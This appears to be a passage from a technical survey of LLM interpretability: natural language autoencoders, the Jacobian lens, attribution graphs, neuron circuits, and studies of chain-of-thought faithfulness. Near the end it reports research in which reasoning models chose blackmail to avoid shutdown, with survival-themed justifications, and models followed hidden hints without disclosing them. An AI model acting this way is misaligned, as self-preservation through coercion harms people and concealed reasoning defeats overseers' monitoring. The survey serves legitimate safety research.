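### Natural language autoencoders

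Probes and axes measure only what a researcher has thought to look for. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary text. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token's vector and writes a description. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, reads the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train them together to minimise

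$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $V$ the verbalizer, $z$ its description and $R$ the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours those that lead to a smaller error. If "a legal text in French" gives an error of 0.2 and "a recipe" gives 0.9, the verbalizer becomes more likely to write the first.

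This loss does not reward text for being true or even readable. In early experiments, some runs began producing garbled text while the reconstruction improved. The researchers prevent this by first training both parts on Claude's summaries of ordinary passages, and by penalising the verbalizer for moving too far from its starting point. The method needs no concept labels, but Claude's idea of what matters in a passage could influence the descriptions.

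The team released NLAs for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The Llama NLA reads layer 53, so researchers can compare it with Goodfire's dictionary for layer 50 on the same text. For Gemma 3 27B, joint training raised the share of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. This measure subtracts the mean, unlike Llama Scope's. The training took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,700 at $3 per GPU-hour.

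Most of the evidence that the descriptions carry real information comes from Claude models. Shuffling the points in a description, paraphrasing it or translating it into French barely hurt the reconstruction, so the reconstruction seems to depend mostly on the description's ordinary meaning rather than on a private code between the two parts.

Editing the descriptions also changed what Claude wrote. In one test, the description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the end of the first line of a couplet about a carrot mentioned a rabbit, and Claude ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description, replacing the rabbit with a mouse, the carrot with cheese and a rhyming word with "house". They then rebuilt an activation from each version of the description and steered Claude with the difference. Claude switched to the new rhyme about half the time. In another test, they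 replaced "reward" with "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers. Claude then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit hadn't mentioned them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that NLAs helped in an auditing test with a deliberately misaligned model.

The descriptions contain many false details (confabulation). For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred on neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tended to worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

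All these checks apply to statements about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. If a description of Llama's activations includes "suspects the user is lying", there is no passage to check it against. The verbalizer is a full language model and could have inferred the suspicion from the topic, even if Llama never represented it. A researcher would need other evidence, such as a steering test, before accepting the claim.

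### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is much simpler and needs no second language model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start by asking what a small change to an activation would do to the model's later output. If a researcher adds a small vector $\delta$ to the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the final layer's stream at position $t'$ changes by approximately

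$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of slopes showing how strongly each number in the first vector affects each number in the second. It differs from one text to the next, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over about 1,000 short texts and over all pairs of positions where $t'$ is the same as $t$ or later:

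$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ estimates its typical effect on the final layer. The model already has a matrix, $W_U$, that turns the final layer's stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, so the lens uses it to produce words:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

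The averaging separates what a direction usually means from how the model uses it in one sentence. Here is an invented example, showing how much a nudge along one direction raises the scores of two words:

| Text | "spider" | "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| A question about the number of legs | 1 | 4 |
| A story about webs | 2 | 0 |
| A list of animals | 3 | −1 |
| Average | 2 | 1 |

In the question about legs, the nudge mainly promotes "eight", because the model uses the idea of a spider to work out the answer. But on average it promotes "spider" more, and the lens reads the direction as "spider". An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and works poorly in earlier layers, where the stream isn't yet in the final layer's format.

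Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* demonstrates this with a Qwen model. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers correctly without writing any reasoning, and the lens is meant to show the intermediate step, "spider". Hugging Face hosts precomputed lenses for specific models, so researchers don't have to compute the Jacobians themselves. In October 2026, Neuronpedia added an improved version called the J++ Lens.

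A word in the readout might be only a by-product, so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the lens directions affect the output. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport. "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before Claude answered, and when they swapped its direction with the one for "Rugby", Claude said "Rugby". They also split representations of various concepts into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new answer into Claude's top five in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%.

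The results on open models are more mixed. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, describes a reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B. When a model is asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, it may first work out "France" and then "Paris". If so, swapping France for another country should work better in the middle layers than swapping Paris. Claude showed this pattern, but on some of the Qwen prompts both swaps worked about equally well. Qwen may therefore have combined a general idea of Frenchness with the request for a capital, without working out France as a separate step.

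A reader of the review tested Neuronpedia's lens for Qwen2.5-7B on a model that silently followed hints. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this, compared with 0.690 for a method based on word counts, but the gap was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance. On control texts with no hidden behaviour, the lens scored 0.591, with a reported interval of 0.532 to 0.659. The reader described this as chance, but the whole interval is above chance if guessing scores 0.5.

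*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports an outright failure. This is weak evidence against the results on larger models, because Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large commercial models and left open whether small ones have a similar structure. But the lens still needs testing on each new model. Even on Claude, its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they just predict the next token.

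### Choosing between the methods

The three methods differ enormously in size. For one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, whose stream has 8,192 numbers, they compare as follows:

| | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers to store | 8,193 | 67 million | About 116 billion |
| Training material | Labelled examples of one property | About 1,000 unlabelled texts | Large amounts of text, with summaries for some of it |
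| Output | A score | A ranked list of tokens | A few short paragraphs |
| Common error | Fires on something that accompanied the property in training | Misses concepts with no single-token name | Invents details |
| Best check | Labelled examples of a new kind | Swap the directions and see if the output changes | Compare claims with the text, then edit and steer |

Probe errors are the hardest to notice in use. A probe returns a plausible number for any text, and users can only discover that the number means little by testing the probe on new labelled examples. When an NLA invents a quotation, the reader has an immediate reason to doubt its output. The lens sometimes produces words that make no sense, which also warns the reader, but the reader can't tell from its output when it has missed something. For instance, "blackmail" may appear only as "black" because Claude's tokenizer splits the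 word.

The compute each method needs limits how widely a researcher can use it. A probe needs little enough to run on every token of every conversation. The lens has to do one extra matrix multiplication per layer and then score words. *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* puts the overhead of monitoring with it at close to zero while a model is writing, provided the set of directions is small. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about 5 million tokens.

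In the refund case, a researcher could therefore run the lens over Llama's whole reply and look for words like "fake" or "refund" where they don't fit the text. They could then use the NLA on the few tokens that look odd. If both methods suggest that Llama knew the correct terms, the researcher could collect similar conversations, label them by hand, and train a probe to search the rest.

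## Tracing how a model computes its answer

An attribution graph is meant to show the steps a model takes from question to answer, whereas probes, lenses and NLAs can only suggest what the model represents at one point. Anthropic introduced these graphs in 2025 on its own Claude models, and researchers have since adapted them for open-weight models.

### How an attribution graph is built

Each graph explains one predicted token on one prompt. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, built theirs for Qwen3 models in five steps:

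1. They swap each MLP for a transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from a few active features. The prediction is never exact, so they add the difference back as an error term. The patched model then gives the same output as the original, but only on this prompt.
2. They record the attention shares and the rescaling factors for the prompt and hold them fixed. Everything between one feature and a later one is now just multiplication and addition.
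3. They calculate how much each active feature adds to every later feature and to the scores of the likeliest next tokens, limiting this to the 7,500 most influential features.
4. They prune the graph, keeping the nodes that carry 80% of the total influence and the connections that carry 98%.
5. They group and label similar features by hand, then change those features in the model to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

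*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for the third step, which can be written as

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,(e_t \cdot J\,d_s)$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of the earlier feature, $d_s$ is its decoder direction, and $e_t$ is the encoder direction of the later feature. The matrix $J$ describes how the frozen parts of the model transform a vector between the two features.

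In a hypothetical example, a feature that promotes the word "an" has a value of 2.5. An "accountant" feature with a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2.0, another feature contributes −0.5, and an earlier layer's error term contributes the remaining 1.0. A researcher can trace the first two contributions further back, but the error term has no inputs in the graph, so its contribution stays unexplained.

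Fixing the attention shares keeps the arithmetic exact, but the graph then can't show why a head attended to one token instead of another. In April 2026, Neuronpedia added circuit tracing that includes attention, using work by OpenMOSS.

### One graph for Qwen3-14B

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3-14B the prompt "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is". The model's next token was "an". To choose "an" over "a", it helps to know that the next word will be "accountant", and the graph suggests that Qwen does:

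1. At the last token, "is", features for accounting and accountants are active.
2. These activate features that promote the start of the word "accountant".
3. Those in turn activate features for saying "a" or "an", which raise the score of "an".

The example sentence contains "a biologist", so copying its article would have given the wrong answer.

The researchers tested this on a set of 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which need "an". When they switched off the features for the planned word, Qwen got "an" right less often, but its accuracy on "a" hardly changed. Multiplying the features by five on examples the models had got wrong made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions, which often fail at this task. Multiplying random features didn't help.

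To test whether the "accountant" features promote "an" directly, Hanna and Ameisen changed them while holding all the other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, so the later features in the graph seem to matter.

The graph is still a partial explanation. Only a small share of the total influence passes through the features for the planned word, probably because much of the rest establishes that an article of some kind comes next. The readable diagram also depends on how people choose to group features. Anyone using such a graph should check how much influence enters through error terms, since these could make a large contribution that nobody can interpret, even when the role of the "accountant" features is clear.

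When Qwen wrote rhyming couplets, its rhyme features influenced the last word of the second line, but there was no strong evidence that the model chose the earlier words in that line to lead up to it.

### Which open models have transcoders

The method needs a transcoder for every layer, which limits it to fairly small models. Hanna and Ameisen used a public set of transcoders for five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each transcoder has 163,840 features. The transcoders for Qwen3-8B's 36 layers have about 48 billion weights in total, six times as many as the model itself. Once the transcoders exist, computing a graph for the 14-billion-parameter model takes a minute or two.

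Llama Scope includes transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, and Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 has them for Gemma 3. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) evaluated 13 public transcoders, all on dense models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. It also examined two open sets of cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can write to several later layers at once, for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Researchers who want to trace Llama 3.3 70B or Kimi K3 would probably have to train a set of transcoders first.

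### Circuits made of neurons

The alternative is to build the graph from the model's own neurons. In Llama, Qwen and other recent models, each MLP neuron computes two scores from the residual stream, a gate $g_i$ and a second score $u_i$, and multiplies them:

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i a_i\,w_i$$

Neuron $i$ adds $a_i w_i$ to the residual stream. The vector $w_i$ is fixed, so the neuron always changes the stream along the same line, forwards or backwards depending on the sign of $a_i$. The MLP's output is exactly the sum of these contributions, so a graph made of neurons needs no transcoders and has no error terms. The usual objection is that neurons respond to too many unrelated things to be worth labelling.

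Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on sentences like "The parents…", where the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked the neurons by influence, kept the top ones and set all the others to their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the preference almost perfectly, and setting only those 200 to their averages removed it. Circuits built from Llama Scope's MLP dictionaries had to be about the same size.

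Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they used the entries of the MLP's output vector instead of the neurons themselves, which made circuits about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues also estimated influence with a better method, which needs one backward pass instead of ten.

They then asked the instruct version for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The automatic search found 257 influential neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, Llama named the capitals of other states, which is good evidence that it works out the state first. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron was enough to make Llama answer with the state instead of its capital. But the six groups leave out 234 of the 257 neurons,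 and steering one group didn't change the top answer.

**Searching for circuits without choosing a task.** Researchers picked these tasks because they expected to find something. Shilov, Fel and colleagues instead ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts and looked for groups of neurons that were repeatedly influential together (*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, 2026).

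One group of six neurons, in six layers of Llama, promotes words that start with a vowel after "an", the reverse of Qwen's "accountant" circuit. The researchers used KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes, to measure the change in Llama's next-token probabilities. When they removed the six neurons, the median divergence on 8,000 prompts was 4.99. It was 0.053 when they kept only those six, plus four that are active on many kinds of text, out of the 86,016 neurons in those layers.

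Other groups of neurons add numbers, close brackets or copy a file name from earlier in the text. However, the groups explained the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. Some of the other prompts may involve groups the search missed, or computations spread over too many neurons for this method.

### Goodfire's study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

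*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, November 2026) makes a broader case for neurons. It reports three main measures from a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

In each layer, the researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of the neuron activations in the experts chosen for a token and set the rest to zero. The model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, the geometric mean probability of the correct token would fall by about 6%. This means that few neurons matter much at any one moment, but the choice of neurons changes with every token, so the result doesn't show that 92.2% of them are useless.

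**Predicting when a neuron fires.** AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Another model used that description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when distinguishing passages that made the neuron fire from random text.

Random text makes this test fairly easy. Suppose a neuron fires on mentions of Colorado. A random passage is likely to be about something unrelated, such as cooking or football, so even a description as vague as "American places" would be enough to tell it from one about Colorado. A harder test would use passages about Utah or skiing, where only a precise description helps. The 95% shows that the descriptions are broadly right, but reveals little about the exact limits of what a neuron responds to.

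**Simulating a neuron.** The researchers removed a neuron, which raises the loss, then replaced its strong activations with values a model had predicted from the neuron's description, token by token. This reversed 73% of the increase in loss that the procedure could repair. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and the procedure could repair at most 0.08, a score of 73% would mean a repair of about 0.058, or 58% of the full increase. This measure is more demanding than the second because the predictions have to be accurate enough for the rest of the model to use.

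The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is hard to do with a wrong description of what a neuron responds to, but it again tests the description only on the strongest activations.

A companion essay, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seem to have several meanings. On this view, a neuron usually grows from one idea into related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". From a rough audit of Qwen3-32B that counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of sides have one main job and 2–4% aren't yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on how many weak activations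 are counted and on what qualifies as one job.

### Whether a learned dictionary is needed

The first replies questioned how far Goodfire's results extend. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
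| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Preserving everything a model predicts for one token can take 286,000 neurons, which is more than a person can read. Explaining one choice, such as "are" over "is", takes far fewer, so comparing the two counts is a bit unfair. The larger count still matters for anyone hoping to understand a whole model this way.

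Goodfire had also left the shared expert, which runs on every token, untouched. If that expert is counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. An MoE may also be a favourable case. Herbst, Wermter and Lee found in *The Expert Strikes Back* that neurons in experts have fewer unrelated meanings than those in dense models. In two other MoE models, inneratom-ai found that much of this difference came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert, but it hadn't yet checked the model Goodfire used.

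testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different concern. Part of the purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour nobody has seen yet, so a lot depends on which prompts researchers test.

In the best direct comparison, which came a month before Goodfire's study, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features are near-copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output directions. These copies were rare in early layers, but in the late layers of most models they tested, they made up around half or more of all feature activations. Transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B contained copies of neurons that other researchers had linked to addition, and removing the copies' contributions cut accuracy on sums from 94.3% to 30.6%.

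Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random seed. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 of them reappeared in the second run, not many more than the 20,480 signed neurons in that MLP layer. They conclude that copies of neurons may be the only structure that transcoders consistently learn from the MLP. However, about 11,500 of those 22,000 features matched no single neuron, which suggests a weaker conclusion.

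Neurons had disadvantages too. Their strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but neurons were harder to interpret once weaker activations were included. Transcoders also had features for specific two-word phrases in 75.6% of cases, while dense models had almost no neurons for such phrases. To translate the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three neurons with mixed meanings, and the transcoder combined neurons into cleaner features for the colour.

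*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) partly defends neurons that seem to mix unrelated meanings. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct responds both to a question about a password cracker and to one about the Gospels, but in both cases it promotes "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. Judged by their effects, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. In *Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

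The main costs compare as follows:

| | Neurons | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Training | None to build a graph | One per layer, often with over a billion weights each |
| Error terms | None, if the graph keeps every neuron | One per layer and token |
| Number to read | Hundreds for a simple task, far more for all predictions | Usually fewer per token |
| Specific concepts | Often spread over several neurons | More likely to have their own feature |
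| Stability | Fixed by the model | Most features change with the seed |

The first two rows make neurons look slightly better than they are. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons in a layer, those neurons were a poor substitute for the MLP until a small correction was trained. With the correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, even though the MLP's output was reconstructed less accurately. Apparently, some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's predictions.

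On this evidence, neurons look like the better starting point for late MLP layers and for large models without public transcoders. The case for dictionaries is stronger in early layers and for narrow concepts. Dictionaries also have a clearer role in the residual stream, which has no neurons, so these results don't make Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B redundant.

Researchers can start a transcoder's features at neuron directions instead of random ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that this made training faster and left fewer unused features. The share of features whose input direction resembled a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%, but this is weak evidence that neurons are the right units, because features in their transcoders often stay close to wherever they start.

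## Studying reasoning models whose chain of thought is visible

An attribution graph explains one token, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. With an open-weight model, a researcher can read the whole chain of thought, record the activations that produced it, change a sentence and let the model continue. Because the same text produces nearly the same activations each time, the researcher can also return to any sentence and sample other continuations from there.

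Researchers study visible chains of thought mainly to find out whether they show how the model reached its answer. A model might get the answer directly from the question and then write plausible steps that have no effect on it.

### DeepSeek R1 and its distilled versions

Much of this research uses distilled versions of R1 because they need far less compute to run. DeepSeek trained R1 itself in several stages, combining large-scale reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on examples.

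Reinforcement learning rewarded R1 for chains of thought that ended in a correct answer, so to some extent it favored backtracking when that helped. A distilled model was trained to predict R1's text, which it can do well by writing "Wait" wherever R1 would, even if reconsidering doesn't help its own calculation. Researchers who find a backtracking direction in a distilled model therefore still need to test whether it exists in R1.

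Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a model uses its chain of thought either. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the answer. To measure how much the answer depended on the chain, they cut the chain short at each token and checked how much the probability of the final answer changed. This dependence fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. A little fine-tuning on good reasoning before reinforcement learning, or an extra reward for using the chain, largely fixed the problem. R1 would need to be tested separately, since it is a much larger model with more elaborate training and may behave differently.

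### Measuring a sentence by resampling

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how much each sentence in a chain of thought changes the final answer. They used the 14-billion-parameter distilled Qwen and ten competition maths problems that it solves 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem they took one chain that reached the right answer and one that didn't. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences.

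For each sentence, the researchers generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote something else in its place. They discarded replacements that meant much the same as the original and compared the answers:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ replaced})\;\|\;p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ kept})\,\big]$$

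One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Five digits at four bits each suggests 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110, so the answer is 19. Suppose the model writes "Let me convert it to decimal first", with these invented results:

| | Answers 19 | Answers 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence kept | 90 | 10 |
| Sentence replaced | 30 | 70 |

The importance is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1), or about 1.03. If replacing a later sentence that does a multiplication only changed the split from 90–10 to 88–12, that sentence would score 0.002. The multiplication is still necessary, but the model almost always does it once it has chosen to convert the number.

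Something similar happened in the real chain. The model's chance of a correct answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, while it pursued the answer 20. It then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model began converting the number to decimal. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer at once, missed the rise because the model hadn't done the conversion yet.

Across the 20 chains, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt, including backtracking, scored higher than those that recalled facts or calculated. Bogdan and colleagues also found attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences, often of the same high-scoring kinds. However, the attention a sentence received from these heads correlated only weakly (0.22) with its effect on later sentences.

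Resampling takes a lot of compute. For a chain of 144 sentences, generating 100 continuations per sentence at an average of about 2,100 tokens each takes roughly 30 million tokens, even without a second set of continuations. The choice of problems also matters, because nearly every sentence would score close to zero on a problem the model always solves.

When researchers delete a sentence from a chain of thought and resample what follows, the model may repeat the idea a few sentences later, which makes the deleted sentence look unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the chain. They applied this to four open reasoning models, including R1-0528, in a fictional scenario where the model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down.

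Sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences in which the models planned the threat were harder to remove and had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the talk of survival is probably a justification written after the fact. That seems right about the sentences, but a model could still represent a threat to itself internally without writing about it.

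They also found that handwritten sentences are a poor way to test a chain of thought. Inserting a handwritten doubt or ethical concern had little effect on the rate of blackmail. When they sampled from the model until it expressed the same kind of thought in its own words, the effects were much larger, and some kinds of sentence eliminated blackmail. The comparison is imperfect because a sampled sentence may contain more than the intended thought, such as a specific alternative plan.

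In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter distilled Qwen multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They chose 40 chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it, then pasted longer and longer pieces of each after the same question without the hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the pieces got longer, and the rise was usually gradual. It also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint. The written steps affected the answer, but someone reading them wouldn't learn that a hint had biased them.

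### Answers that a model reaches early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for the final answer in the activations of R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b before the text revealed it. They compared three ways of predicting the answer from the first part of a chain:

- A probe reads the activations. Ordinary linear probes on single tokens did little better than guessing, so the researchers used one that learns which earlier tokens to combine.
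- Forced answering interrupts the model and makes it choose an option.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the text and says which answer the model has settled on, if any.

On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor caught up much later. On the graduate-level questions in GPQA, all three started near chance and improved more gradually. The researchers summarised this by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose. A value near zero means that they rose together:

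| Model | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Boppana and colleagues call the MMLU chains performative, meaning that the model keeps writing as if undecided after it has become confident. Because the probe and forced answering agree, the probe is unlikely to be working out the answers itself. The rest of the chain can still be useful after an early answer, because the model may be checking it. On a question about Python 3, R1 was 90% confident in an answer that suited Python 2, then identified the difference and changed its answer.

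The evidence on backtracking and sudden realisations is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, they occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's confidence shifts a lot. In the detailed results for R1 on MMLU, they occur in 2.0% of steps when the probe is confident throughout and in 4.5% of steps otherwise, which is a clear difference but far from exclusive. The researchers also found that changes in the probe's prediction did not consistently come before or after changes of mind in the text.

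On MMLU, stopping R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% kept 97% of the model's accuracy and cut token use by 68%. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of its accuracy and cut token use by half.

Early in an MMLU chain, the probe could predict R1's answer much better than the answers of its distilled versions. A distilled model may therefore need its chain for a question that R1 can answer almost immediately. R1's size probably explains much of this difference, since the smallest distilled model was also the slowest to settle on an answer.

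Early commitment occurs in decisions about tool use as well as in exam questions. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used a linear probe to predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, in some cases before the model had generated any tokens. Steering the model along the probe's direction reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The model often then justified the new decision in its chain of thought.

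### Steering backtracking and uncertainty

Researchers can also try to change how a model reasons. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) studied three distilled models, a Llama with 8 billion parameters and Qwens with 1.5 and 14 billion. The models answered 500 questions on topics from logic to creative problem solving, and GPT-4o labelled where each chain of thought backtracked, expressed uncertainty, tested an example or recalled a fact. Like the Assistant Axis, each steering vector is the difference between two average activations, one over the passages that show a behaviour and the other over all the text. The first average includes the token just before each passage, because the change in behaviour may be determined there. The researchers then estimated which layer had the most effect on the next token, excluding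 early layers where the vector mostly reflected particular words. For backtracking, they chose layer 12 of 32 in the Llama and layer 29 of 48 in the larger Qwen.

On 50 new questions, adding the vectors generally produced more backtracking, uncertainty and example testing, and subtracting them produced less. The backtracking and uncertainty vectors overlapped moderately. This makes sense because a model often expresses doubt before it changes course.

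The experiment measured how much of the text showed each behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the model reasoned better or worse. GPT-4o also labelled both the passages used to build the vectors and the steered answers. If GPT-4o counted sentences as backtracking mainly because they began with "Wait", the vector might only make the model write such sentences. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) relies even more directly on vocabulary. It measures backtracking as the share of words that are "wait" or "hmm", after checking this measure against human and GPT-4o judgements. A stricter test would plant a mistake in the chain of thought and count how often steering leads the model to fix it.

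Venhoff and colleagues say it remains open whether their results apply to models trained with reinforcement learning. Goodfire's steering of the full R1 suggests that R1 also has directions for some reasoning behaviours, but nobody has shown that they work the same way.

### Dictionary features that seem to encode reasoning

To find reasoning features in a dictionary, researchers usually run the model on chains of thought and on ordinary text, then pick the features that are much more active on the chains of thought. But these texts also differ in vocabulary, so a feature for the word "wait" would look like a reasoning feature.

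Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this on six models, mainly Gemma 3 but also the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words most strongly associated with each feature into the ordinary text, which activated 45% to 90% of the features.

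That range includes small effects. In the distilled Llama, the inserted words had at least a small effect on 77 of the 100 features with one dataset and 59 with another, but a large effect on only 46 and 25, respectively.

For the features that didn't respond to inserted words, Gemini 3 Pro looked for counterexamples. It wrote text without reasoning that activated the feature, and reworded real reasoning so that the feature no longer activated. It found enough counterexamples that none of the 248 features in the main tests qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases like "Let's break down" or "We are given".

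One explanation, from Ma and colleagues, is that a dictionary limited to a few features per token tends to capture the word "Wait" and lose what the model is reconsidering. The word looks much the same every time, so one feature can represent it, while the content being reconsidered varies and would take many features.

The tests are strict, and a model given ten attempts could probably find exceptions to many features that researchers accept. The tests also can't rule out that reasoning is spread across several features. The abstract describes the changes from steering as minimal, but steering one feature lowered Gemma's GPQA score from 37.9% to 13.6%. Strong steering could have damaged the model, so this drop doesn't show that the feature represents reasoning.

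Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, make the stronger claim that reasoning in the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen depends on a few specialised features. As evidence, they report that suppressing the three most active features while the model wrote its chain of thought made the mathematical formatting worse, and that suppressing one of them made the chain longer and more repetitive. But suppressing the most active features would disturb almost any kind of writing, and one would expect worse formatting if these features mainly represent the style of a maths solution.

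Part of the problem may be that ordinary dictionaries represent one token at a time, whereas backtracking usually takes a sentence or more. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) reports on dictionaries that represent whole chunks of text. After the researchers removed words like "wait" but kept the change of direction, a chunk-level dictionary still detected 66% of backtracking passages, compared with under 5% for two token-level dictionaries. This is good evidence that some features can detect backtracking without the usual words, but it doesn't show that the model uses those features to backtrack.

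### Whether important-looking steps matter

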